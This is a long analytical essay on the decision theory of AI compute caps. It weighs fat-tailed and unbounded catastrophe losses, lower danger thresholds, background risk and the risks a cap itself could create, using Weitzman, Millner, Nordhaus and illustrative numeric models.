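Whether their absence counts as a loss depends on how a theory of welfare compares populations of different sizes. Average utilitarianism judges an outcome by the average utility of the people in it, while total utilitarianism uses the sum. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's utility before adding, so an extra life improves the world only if its utility exceeds that level.

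In this invented example, a utility of zero means a life barely worth living, and the critical level is 2:

| Principle | 8 billion people at 10 | 1 million survivors at −5 | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | −5 | undefined |
| Total | 80 billion | −5 million | 0 |
| Critical-level | 64 billion | −7 million | 0 |

Millner says that Weitzman and his critics implicitly use average utility. That is an odd choice for studying catastrophes, since it makes a million miserable survivors as bad as 8 billion equally miserable people and leaves the value of extinction undefined. It also implies that adding someone with a utility of −5 to a population with an average of −10 is an improvement.

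Total utilitarianism avoids these results but leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Millner prefers the critical-level version, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, though it can rank a billion mildly good lives below one bad one. With a critical level of 2, a billion people at welfare level 1 score −1 billion, while a single person at −1 scores −3. Millner thinks this result is easier to accept than the problems with the other two versions.

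Millner finds that the critical-level version dampens the effect of catastrophes on expected welfare. As consumption, C, approaches zero, the population must too, which leaves fewer people to suffer. With a relative risk aversion of 2, each survivor's misery grows like 1/C. If the population shrinks like C², total misery shrinks like C, toward zero. Millner considers a population decline at least that steep very likely, although he says that only bounded utility would guarantee a finite result for every possible risk.

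The dampening comes from counting people instead of averaging over them, so it also occurs under total utilitarianism. It applies only to the misery of survivors. Millner's model has one future period, so it leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent.

### How large the future could be

Growiec and Prettner include those generations. In their model, humanity faces a constant probability M of extinction in each period (a year, in the examples here), and its population grows at a constant rate n for as long as it survives. If welfare per person stays the same, expected total welfare is finite as long as

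(1 − M)(1 + n) < 1

which means, roughly, that the extinction risk has to be higher than the growth rate. They also let the weight on population size vary between 0, which counts only the average utility in each year, and 1, which counts the total. For an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and growth of 0.2%, their formula gives:

| Weight on population size | Expected future, in years of the present population's welfare |
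|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 670,000 |
| 1 (total) | infinite |

The argument for a near-zero cap assumes an unbounded loss, but the loss is unbounded only if the population grows forever. After 100,000 years of growth at 0.2% a year, there would be more people than atoms in the observable universe. If the population stays constant, the expected future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, whichever weight is used.

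The result also depends on the other dangers humanity faces. With a constant population, raising the extinction risk from 0.1% to 1% a year cuts the expected future from 1,000 years to 100. Growiec and Prettner conclude, paradoxically, that the more extinction risk people acknowledge, the less they have to gain by investing in the future, including in preventing extinction. They make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk. Even if a compute cap prevented an AI catastrophe, it could save only the years that humanity could expect to survive its other risks.

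An infinite expectation can also arise without endless growth if the extinction risk is unknown. Suppose the population is constant and the annual risk, M, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1%. For any particular M above zero, the expected future is 1/M years, which is finite. But the average of 1/M over the whole range is infinite because of the values of M near zero. As in Weitzman's theorem, uncertainty about a parameter makes the tail fat enough for the average to be infinite.

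This infinity is much milder than Weitzman's, however. Counting only the first million years gives an expected future of about 980 years, and counting the first billion gives about 1,670, so a cut-off a thousand times later less than doubles the answer. In the earlier example of Weitzman's price, moving the cut-off from 10 to 20 units below the centre multiplied the result by about 200,000. Anyone who thinks humanity can't last more than a billion years therefore gets a fairly modest number, unless the population could also become enormous.

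A catastrophe worse than extinction raises the same issue, with misery in place of lost value. The total misery would be unlimited only if there were no limit on the number of victims, how long the catastrophe lasted or how much each victim suffered.

### Weitzman's statistics applied to AI

Weitzman derived his fat tail from ignorance, and much about AI is also unknown. But to apply his argument to AI, someone would have to specify what the data are and what the unknown scale parameter is.

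In the climate version, the data are loosely the findings of studies, and the scale parameter resembles climate sensitivity. The closest equivalent for AI would be the amount of potential harm added by a doubling of training compute. Nobody has measured this, and scaling laws don't provide it because they relate compute only to prediction error.

Weitzman's model requires independent observations from a single unchanging distribution. The AI models already trained are the obvious source of data, but they may not meet that requirement. MIRI counted about 30 above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and because developers use similar methods and data, these may provide far fewer than 30 independent observations. The methods also keep changing, and Weitzman notes that learning about extremes is much harder when the process itself evolves. If there is a danger threshold, models below it may provide no evidence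 about the size of the loss above it.

The number of independent observations matters enormously. The next table uses Weitzman's formula with k = 1, measuring distance in units of the observed spread:

| Independent observations | Chance of landing at least 10 units below the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 32 |
| 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 30 | 1 in 44 billion |

The probability of an extreme outcome changes by a factor of more than a billion depending on whether an analyst treats 30 similar models as one observation or as 30. Yet the price of a sure unit of future consumption is infinite in every row, and this results from the form of the prior, not from anything learned about AI.

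Switching to the maximum-entropy prior that Millner discusses would not remove the infinity if the underlying distribution is normal. Millner also doubts that consumption growth has a single scale parameter at all, which is a more serious problem for the AI case. Climate scientists have a physical reason to relate warming to the logarithm of carbon dioxide, but there is no comparable law for the harm AI could do.

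Millner points out that replacing the uninformative prior with expert opinion would count the same evidence twice, because the experts have already seen the observations used to update the prior. This applies to AI too, since forecasters base their estimates partly on how existing models behave.

Weitzman ranked "runaway computer systems" below climate change but gave no argument specific to them. He thought asteroids were much better understood, and he put the chance of a large impact over two centuries at about one ten-thousandth of the 1% chance he gave to a climate cataclysm.

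AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids by his test of how much people already know. We have no long record of advanced AI systems, and no obvious equivalent of the natural selection that he thought would limit the damage from modified crops. He also thought that climate catastrophes might develop slowly enough for people to learn and change course, which may not be true of AI. His ranking is therefore weak evidence that the tail for AI is thin, but not knowing how thick the tail is isn't evidence that the loss has no limit, either.

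### Models of heavy-tailed AI losses

A few researchers have tried to model the distribution of AI losses directly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a system that is stable until a control parameter, which could be training compute, passes a critical value, and then jumps to a new and harmful state. The loss is zero below the critical value, and in the main example it grows as a power of the amount by which the parameter exceeds that value.

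Whether the losses have a heavy tail (roughly, a power-law one) depends on what Perrier assumes about the control parameter, here compute. Suppose the loss is proportional to the amount by which compute exceeds the critical value. Then the probability of very large losses falls in the same way as the probability of very large training runs, whether exponentially or as a power law. An effective cap on compute would limit the loss, and one below the critical value would reduce it to zero.

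The paper's main theorem also assumes that the distance past the critical value needed to produce a given loss shrinks to zero as the loss grows, but in the main example that distance increases. Reducing the chance of crossing the critical value would still help, but the example doesn't support the paper's claim that this chance is effectively the same as the chance of an extreme loss. Perrier doesn't fit the model to any data and acknowledges that there is very little empirical evidence about AI risk.

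*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to produce estimates despite the lack of data. One team would write detailed stories about catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. In one of the paper's AI examples, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars.

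For each type of catastrophe, the method multiplies the estimated frequency by the average estimated loss, which Carpenter and colleagues assume is finite. They also assume that the loss distribution has a moment-generating function. If that function is finite, as is usual, the tail is thin in Weitzman's sense. They say the framework could accommodate more extreme distributions, but someone would still have to choose one. Underwriters would use their judgement to make the estimates for imagined disasters, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that there would be no actual losses to check those estimates against. Their basic error model assumes that errors in the estimates average out to zero, which is optimistic for events that nobody has experienced.

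They also divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that "God alone knows". Writing more stories moves events out of the last group, but the estimate still omits whatever remains there. An underwriter can price an attack on the subway, but the method doesn't determine how much to add for disasters that nobody has thought of.

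## When an unbounded loss drives the cap to zero

Even if the loss from an AI catastrophe has no upper limit, the best compute cap isn't necessarily zero. Economists have had the equivalent argument about climate change. Weitzman's infinite price is for one very small unit of future consumption, but his critics pointed out that governments have to decide how much to spend in total.

### An infinite price for the first unit

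Marginal willingness to pay is what people would give up for the next small unit of something, while total willingness to pay is what they would give up altogether. Each unit of resources that reaches the future leaves people there a little less poor, so the next unit is worth less. Horowitz and Lange (2014) show in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* that wherever Weitzman's price is the right thing to calculate, society should devote only a finite amount of resources to protecting itself against climate change. Millner attributes the same objection to the economist Larry Karp.

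The value of storing another unit can fall very quickly. In the earlier example, people store goods for a future generation that has a 1% chance of having nothing. Once they have stored 1% of their consumption, another stored unit is worth 99 present units, and once they have stored 5%, it is worth 4.4. At about 13% it is worth one, so they should stop there.

If the future generation is less likely to have nothing, they should stop sooner:

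| Chance of having nothing | Share of consumption worth storing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% |
| one in a million | 0.63% |
| one in a billion | 0.063% |

The first unit has infinite value in every row. Yet even if the future generation were certain to have nothing, people today should store only half of what they have, which would leave both generations with the same amount.

The two quantities are easy to confuse, and at least one critic of Weitzman seems to have done so. In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick assumes that every change in consumption within a fixed range is equally likely. He calculates that people would pay 0.9% of their current consumption to insure the future if the worst possible loss were 25%, and 13.3% if it were 95%. But his formula gives the price of one more unit, not the share of their consumption that people would pay. For a worst loss of 99.9%,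 it gives about 670%, and nobody could pay 670% of their consumption.

McKitrick makes a stronger point when he says that nobody would be left to collect on the insurance after an asteroid that killed everyone. Horowitz and Lange argue more generally that an analyst has to consider both how much extra consumption would be worth in each possible future and how much of the investment would arrive there. If whatever ruins the future in the storage example also destroys the stored goods, the infinite value belongs to goods that never arrive, and the best amount to store drops from 13% to zero.

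William Nordhaus, whose DICE model Weitzman had criticised, objected that the dismal theorem doesn't contain any policies. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) asks how the best policy changes when an analyst includes more and more unlikely events. Nordhaus imagines officials deciding how far from a geological fault people must build. They choose 100 metres when they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then include those with a 0.1% chance, then a 0.01% chance, and so on. If the distance soon levels off, ordinary analysis works. If it goes from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000 and never levels off, there is no best distance, a case Nordhaus calls "strong tail dominance".

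He points out that extreme events can dominate expected welfare without having much effect on which policy is best. The worst asteroids may account for nearly all the expected loss from asteroids, but if nothing could stop them, they shouldn't affect what we do about the others.

### Policies that change the tail

Millner accepts the mathematics of the objection but thinks it relies too heavily on a guaranteed transfer to the future. Spending on climate policy makes extreme warming less likely rather than delivering a fixed quantity of goods, and some chance of disaster may remain however much society spends. So he lets the policy change the tail of the distribution. This version is closer to the AI case, since a compute cap would reduce the probability of catastrophe rather than leave supplies for the survivors.

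Millner finds that expected welfare is finite only if

g(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1)

where:

- a is the share of current consumption that society spends on cutting emissions, from 0 to 1.
- g(a) measures how quickly extreme warming becomes less likely. The probability density of a very high temperature T falls like T^(−g(a)), so a higher g(a) means a thinner tail. More spending raises g(a) or leaves it the same.
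- γ (gamma) measures how steeply damage rises. At very high temperatures, consumption falls like T^(−γ).
- η is relative risk aversion, as before.

The condition compares how fast disasters get worse with how fast they become less likely. Let γ and η both be 2, and divide extreme warming into bands of 10 to 20°C, 20 to 40°C, and so on. Each time the temperature doubles, consumption falls to a quarter and the loss of utility quadruples. If g(a) is 4, each band is an eighth as likely as the one before, so it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If g(a) is 2, each band is half as likely and adds twice as much, so the total is infinite. The dividing line is 3, where every band adds the same amount, which matches the formula's 1 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 3.

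There are three possibilities:

- If the condition holds at every level of spending, expected welfare is always finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.
- If the condition holds only above some level of spending, d, then spending less than d leaves an infinite expected loss. Society should spend more than d, but the best amount is still finite and less than everything.
- If the condition fails at every level, expected welfare is minus infinity whatever society does, and the usual calculation can't identify a best policy.

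Millner suggests a way to rank policies even when all of them have an expected welfare of minus infinity. The method ignores warming above some very high temperature, so that every policy has a finite value, and finds the best policy. It then repeats this with higher and higher cut-offs. As the cut-off rises, the benefit of spending a little more grows without limit, while the cost stays finite unless society is already spending everything it has. So if the best policy converges as the cut-off rises, it must converge to a = 1, the maximum.

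This result holds only if extra spending keeps reducing the risk of the very worst outcomes. If it did not, the growing benefit would disappear, and society would be in the position of Nordhaus's asteroid planners.

Millner doesn't think anyone can rule out an infinite expected loss at every level of spending. Roe and Baker's simple model of climate sensitivity gives a g(a) of about 2. With the DICE damage exponent of γ = 2, the condition holds only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's estimate of about 6.7 for γ, η would have to be below 1.15. Both limits are well under the value of 2 that Weitzman considered plausible.

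Spending everything on the climate would leave people today with nothing to live on, and most readers will take that as a sign that the mathematics has gone wrong. A near-zero compute cap is much less drastic, because people would lose whatever new models could have offered but keep the rest of the economy and perhaps existing models. The absurdity of the climate result is therefore weaker evidence against the same reasoning about AI.

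### An illustrative model of a cap

A very simple model is enough to show how the size of the loss affects the cap. It has three assumptions, and the numbers in them are invented purely for illustration:

- With a cap of C FLOP, the probability of catastrophe is C/10^28.
- Each tenfold cut in the cap below 10^27 costs one unit.
- A catastrophe costs H units.

A cap of 10^27 therefore costs nothing and leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, while a cap of 10^26 costs one unit and leaves a 1% chance. In general:

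expected loss = H × C/10^28 + log₁₀(10^27/C)

To find the best cap, consider lowering it by 1%. This always costs about 0.0044 units, and it removes 1% of the expected loss from catastrophe, H × C/10^28. It is worth doing as long as that expected loss is above roughly 0.43 units. The best cap is the one at which it equals 0.43, which gives

C = 10^27 / (0.23 H)

| Loss from catastrophe (H) | Best cap, in FLOP | Chance of catastrophe at that cap | Cost of the cap | Total expected loss |
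|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 10^25 | 1 in 230 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^23 | 1 in 23,000 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10^21 | 1 in 2.3 million | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Multiplying the loss by 100 divides the best cap by 100. The best cap is above zero for any finite H, but it approaches zero as H grows, without settling at any positive value. In Nordhaus's terms, this is strong tail dominance.

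The cost of the cap rises much more slowly, by two units for each hundredfold increase in H, because every tenfold cut is assumed to cost the same one unit. If each cut cost ten units, every best cap in the table would be ten times higher.

For this reason, no single row means much. If a unit is a trillion dollars, the deaths of everyone alive come to about 12,000 units at Weitzman's rough value of a life, and the best cap is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is close to MIRI's 10^24 only by coincidence, since the numbers used here are invented and MIRI chose its threshold in a different way.

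The shape of the probability distribution matters as much as H does. In this model, every tenfold cut removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the danger threshold might prefer to spread the same 10% evenly over the ten tenfold steps between 10^17 and 10^27. Each cut would then remove one percentage point of risk, which is worth H/100 units, and would still give up one unit. All ten cuts are worth making if H is above 100, and none are if it is below. Under this assumption, a finite loss of 101 units is enough to justify a near-zero cap of 10^17 FLOP, which a phone could perform in a little over a day.

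### A lower edge to the danger

Suppose we keep the original model but assume that no run of 10^25 FLOP or less could cause a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe for larger runs is then (C − 10^25)/10^28.

For H = 100 the best cap is still 4 × 10^25. Once H exceeds about 430, the best cap is 10^25, whether H is 10,000, a million or infinite. The formula would give a lower cap, but going below 10^25 no longer reduces the risk and still adds one unit of loss for each tenfold cut. When H is infinite, every cap above 10^25 has an infinite expected loss, while a cap of 10^25 has an expected loss of two units.

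The edge plays the same role as d in Millner's analysis. An infinite loss rules out every level of compute on the dangerous side of the edge, but gives no reason to lower the cap further. The argument for a near-zero cap therefore needs the danger to extend down to near-zero compute, and making the loss bigger doesn't show that it does.

### Risk that no cap removes

Background risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains whatever the cap. It might come from a pandemic, a nuclear war, or AI models that already exist. (Some risks might instead rise as the cap gets stricter, and those would change the answer.)

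Suppose the background risk is 1%. If H is 10,000, this adds 100 units to the expected loss of every cap. Since it adds the same amount to all of them, the best cap is still 4 × 10^23. Nordhaus makes a similar observation about climate policy: uncertainties that are separate from the effect of the policy cancel out of the cost-benefit calculation. (Simply adding the two probabilities assumes that the two catastrophes can't both happen. If they are independent, the best cap is about 1% higher.)

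If H is infinite, expected loss can no longer rank the caps. One per cent of infinity is infinite, so every cap has an infinite expected loss, including caps below the lower edge, which were safe before. Subtracting the background risk doesn't help, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. The philosophers Tarsney and Wilkinson describe a broader form of this problem in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. If there is any chance that the future is infinite, the expected total value of every option is infinite or undefined, so adding up value no longer supports any practical conclusion. They think this might be a reason to give up one of the assumptions behind the sum, such as risk neutrality.

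One way to rescue the argument for a near-zero cap is to treat an infinite loss as the limit of larger and larger finite losses. John Q (2004), in *Paradoxes and infinity*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that paradoxes of infinity always come from badly posed problems or from taking limits in the wrong way. He proposes that if a result holds for every finite number but reverses at infinity, the problem was set up wrongly. On this approach, the analyst finds the cap for each finite H and then takes the limit as H grows, which is zero with or without background risk. Millner's rising temperature cut-off works in much the same way.

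But the limit gives only a direction, because for any positive cap the negotiators choose, a lower one is better if H is large enough. A cap of exactly zero doesn't help, because in this model it would require infinitely many tenfold cuts, at infinite cost. If there is a lower edge at 10^25, the best cap for any finite H never falls below it, so the limit is also 10^25.

Another way to avoid the infinite sum is to choose the cap with the lowest probability of catastrophe and consider costs only to break ties. This rule also pushes the cap towards zero if there is no lower edge, and sets it at exactly 10^25 if there is one. The recommendation therefore depends on whether there is a lower edge, no matter how the analyst handles infinity.

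### Evidence from models already trained

The most obvious evidence for a lower edge is that developers have already trained very large models and humanity has survived. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its page on model counts lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

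Some recent models may be larger. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, based on the number of chips a company could plausibly have used for three months. Nobody has confirmed this figure. Even the better estimates are uncertain, since several developers had published too little for Epoch AI to estimate their training compute directly when it compiled its list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

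Survival doesn't prove that runs of up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP are safe, for several reasons. If it did, the best cap in the illustrative model would instead be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's limit, for every H above about 9.

Grok 4's safety record applies to 5 × 10^26 FLOP used with the methods and data that xAI had at the time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, the low estimate, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP will match Grok 4 after five years, and one of about 8 × 10^21 will after ten. The compute needed to match Grok 4, which appears to have been safe, would fall below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just under six years, or in about a year and a half at the high estimate, a factor of 60. A lower edge in FLOP therefore holds, at best, only for a particular date.

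The largest run also may not be the most informative one. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI used more data to pretrain Grok 4 than anyone had before, yet observers didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. If so, Grok 4 is poor evidence about what a developer with better algorithms could produce with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

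Much of that skill comes from experiments that don't appear in the compute figure for the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went on the final training runs of released models. Competitors who learn which methods worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that running a model with frontier performance, as opposed to training one, becomes possible on consumer hardware within a year.

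The research restrictions in MIRI's draft could slow the edge's decline. Inspectors would probably use a whitelist that limits monitored runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement. This would help preserve whatever safety record older models had built up. The whitelist would not address hidden clusters, which MIRI acknowledges would remain a problem.

Post-training can make a model more capable long after its release, though MIRI's draft limits it to 0.02% of the compute used in Grok 4's original training run. Users can also give a model new tools. A year without disaster therefore shows only how the model behaved in the forms people had tried by then.

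A model capable of causing a catastrophe may not have caused one yet. MIRI lists several reasons why tests are a poor substitute for waiting: results often don't carry over to the real world, and testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities and rarely study how people and AI systems interact more broadly. MIRI also noted in 2025 that AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

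Survival so far might be weak evidence that the danger threshold is high. The illustrative model starts with a 5% chance that the threshold is below 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If crossing the threshold always led to immediate catastrophe, survival would cut this chance to zero. But if a dangerous model had only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by now, survival would cut it to about 4.5%. For H = 1 million, the best cap would then rise only slightly, from 4.3 × 10^21 to 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

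Existing models do weaken the case for a very low cap in another way. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If that much compute was already enough for catastrophe, then dangerous models already exist, and they are part of the background risk because a cap on new training can't remove them. A cap could still prevent people from training many more, with better methods and perhaps with less care. But the illustrative model exaggerates what a cap below 10^25 would achieve, because it treats all the danger from models of that size as avoidable.

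**Survivorship.** Anyone who looks at the record will find that humanity survived, whether the risk from AI was high or low, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to look. How much this weakens the evidence that the models were safe is controversial. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to think that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he couldn't have concluded anything if they had hit him, and humanity's survival may likewise favour the view that the models were safe. Smaller disasters don't raise this problem, because people would be alive to remember an AI accident that killed a million. The absence of such accidents is useful evidence, but only to the extent that large AI disasters would come with smaller ones as a warning.

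The evidence is better at lower levels of compute, where people have trained more models, for longer, with a wider variety of methods. As a crude estimate, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next model is dangerous, after n safe ones, at 1/(n + 2) for someone who starts out knowing nothing about the risk. That is about 3% after 30 models, and about 0.03% after the 3,200 or more systems of all sizes in Epoch's database, which goes back to 1950. Neither figure is zero, and both treat the models as independent trials, which overstates the evidence for safety. To establish a level of compute below which a catastrophe is impossible, someone would have to explain which abilities a catastrophe requires and why such a small run can't produce them. This is easy for a run that takes a phone one second, but nobody has done it for 10^24 FLOP.

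If the loss is unbounded, even a small doubt that runs below the edge are safe brings back the argument for a near-zero cap. Suppose someone is 99% sure that runs below 10^25 are safe and gives the remaining 1% to the original model, in which even the smallest runs carry some danger. The best cap stays at 10^25 until H reaches about 43,000 and then starts to fall, reaching 4 × 10^23 when H is a million. If the doubt is only one in a million, the best cap stays at 10^25 until H reaches about 430 million and then falls toward zero as before.

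With a finite loss, however, being fairly sure of the edge can be enough to justify a much higher cap. At American figures for the value of a life, the deaths of everyone alive amount to a loss of about 80,000 units, and the original model then gives a best cap of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Someone who is 99% sure of the edge would set the cap at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times higher.

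## Catastrophic risks on the side of the cap

The illustrative model assigns a loss of one unit to each tenfold cut in the cap, and the argument for a near-zero cap works only if all such losses are finite. But a cap might contribute to an extinction-level or permanent disaster. It could deprive people of AI that would have protected them from something else, start a war, entrench an oppressive government, or permanently leave humanity at its present level of technology. If any of these is possible, the loss from a cap is unbounded, as is the loss from AI training.

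### Protection that people would forgo

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, also thinks that never developing it would be tragic. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on an interview he gave, he sees a small chance that humanity will overreact and never build it. He also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, could help prevent existential risks from biology or nanotechnology.

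How much this matters depends on how long people would have to wait. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the risk from asteroids and nuclear war recurs every year, whereas the arrival of superintelligence may be dangerous only once. If humanity survives it, a benign superintelligence might permanently remove the other dangers. The post's author puts the chance that something, AI or otherwise, will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and calls this a subjective judgement.

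The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. If advanced AI would eliminate all of that risk, a cap that delayed AI by 20 years would add about two percentage points to the probability of extinction. The cap would be worthwhile only if it reduced the extinction risk from AI's arrival by more than that. But according to the post, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's figure, the delay would add only 0.2 percentage points. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such estimate very speculative.

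The evidence for this benefit is thin. No AI system has yet stopped a pandemic, and a model that helps people design vaccines might also help them design pathogens. MIRI lists biological weapons among the AI catastrophes it wants to prevent. Advanced AI could therefore make pandemics more likely or less likely, and nobody knows which. A cap also wouldn't remove every useful tool. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less than 10^24 FLOP to train, so MIRI's limit would have allowed it, although a near-zero cap would not have.

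### War over enforcement

One country that secretly trained large models could defeat the purpose of a cap, which gives other countries a reason to use force against it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that a pause is impractical, partly because it would work only if every government and every computer firm complied. It doubts that the United States, China, Russia, India and others would trust one another enough to stop, or to let foreign inspectors examine their most advanced hardware and software. If countries agreed to a pause anyway, the same distrust could make them quick to suspect cheating.

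No country has fought a war over limits on computing, but countries have used force to stop others from developing weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without setting off a wider war. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist. These cases show that enforcement can lead to violence and can be based on wrong evidence. Neither attack threatened humanity's survival. A nuclear war between great powers would be far worse, but *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that even this probably wouldn't kill everybody.

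Countries might also go to war over AI if there were no cap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, includes war between great powers among the main dangers of AI, along with loss of control, misuse and authoritarian lock-in. MIRI favours building an "off switch", the ability to halt AI development worldwide, which it considers the most viable way to avoid all of them. Deciding whether a cap would make war more likely requires comparing the probability of war with and without one, and there is little historical evidence for estimating either.

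### Oppression and stagnation

To enforce a near-zero cap, governments would have to monitor almost every powerful computer for as long as the ban lasted. Officials with that much access could use it against political opponents, and a worldwide regime would have no foreign rivals to bring it down. MIRI accepts that even the much looser agreement it proposes would add some risk of authoritarian abuse.

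The evidence that such a regime could last forever is mostly theoretical. No totalitarian government has lasted a century, although none has ruled the whole world. Advanced AI might also be a better tool for oppression than a cap. In the same interview, Bostrom discussed how AI could make surveillance more effective and help a tyranny become permanent. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* mentions AI-fuelled concentrations of power as one of several reasons to support restraint, apart from the fear of losing control of AI. A cap would deny the most capable models to everyone, including would-be tyrants.

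A cap could cause stagnation even without a tyrant, if governments never get round to lifting it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses "indefinite" for a pause with no fixed, predictable end, which need not last forever. It notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, and that the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a pause of perhaps a million years.

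A very long delay isn't necessarily a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The same post cites an old calculation by Bostrom that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. The trade makes sense if humanity's future could last a billion years, since 10 million years is 1% of that. On this view, what matters is whether people eventually lift the cap. (The growth and longer lives that people would miss in the meantime are finite losses.)

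Defenders of a cap can reply that, unlike extinction, a cap is reversible. This is a good answer to the worry about stagnation, because the next generation can repeal a cap that turns out to be a mistake, and the draft treaties include procedures for loosening their limits. But repeal can't help people who died in a war or a pandemic while the cap was in force, and an oppressive government could block it. Officials might also wait forever for proof that superintelligence is safe.

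Reversibility therefore makes a permanent loss less likely but doesn't rule it out. That may be enough for someone who compares probabilities, but it doesn't save premise 4 of the argument for a near-zero cap. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of AI catastrophe outweighs every finite loss, so does a one-in-a-trillion chance that nobody ever lifts the cap.

### Infinite losses on both sides

If a catastrophe is infinitely bad, background risk makes the expected loss infinite under every cap. An analyst might hope to cancel this risk out informally, since it is the same under every cap. The risks that a cap creates don't cancel out even in this informal sense, because they depend on how strict the cap is.

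Pascal's wager has the same difficulty. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers, because even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth more than any finite sacrifice. The philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use the same argument. Critics also answered that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward followers of a different religion or even honest doubters. Every way of life then has some chance of an infinite reward, so expected value no longer favours Pascal's choice.

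Negotiators could still choose the cap with the lowest probability of catastrophe, just as someone could choose the god who seems most likely to exist. That seems sensible, but it gives up much of the original appeal. Pascal's wager and the argument for a near-zero cap were both supposed to work for any probability above zero, and now the choice depends on which probability is higher.

The trouble can arise even if no single outcome is infinitely good or bad. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, invented the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins money if this takes an odd number of tosses and loses money if it takes an even number. The stakes grow without limit:

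| First heads on toss | Probability | Pay-off | Probability × pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +$2 | +$1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2 | −$1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +$2.67 | +$1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4 | −$1/4 |

If we add up the last column in this order, the total approaches $0.69, so the game looks worth playing. But if we rearrange the list so that five losses follow each gain, the total approaches −$0.11. The rearranged list still contains every possible result exactly once, so it describes the same game. We can get any total, including plus or minus infinity, by choosing the order, because the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone add up to minus infinity.

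A strict cap could resemble the Pasadena game if it prevented some disasters and caused others, and if the worst in each group became rarer too slowly for the group's expected harm to be finite. An analyst could then make the cap look good or bad by changing the order in which they added up the disasters. Wars, pandemics and rogue AI systems have no natural order, unlike the game's coin tosses, but Nover and Hájek don't think a natural order would solve the problem. They also reject proposals to allow only finitely many outcomes or only bounded utility.

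### The lowest total probability of catastrophe

None of this happens if the losses are finite, however large. Suppose an AI catastrophe and a catastrophe caused by the cap would each produce a loss of H. A cap's expected loss is then H times the total probability of catastrophe, plus the cap's non-catastrophic losses. As H grows, the non-catastrophic losses matter less, and the best cap approaches the one with the lowest total probability of catastrophe.

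In the illustrative model, the chance of an AI catastrophe is C/10^28 with a cap of C FLOP. Now suppose that each tenfold cut below 10^27 also adds 0.01 to the probability of some other catastrophe. This number is invented too. The total probability becomes

C/10^28 + 0.01 × log₁₀(10^27/C)

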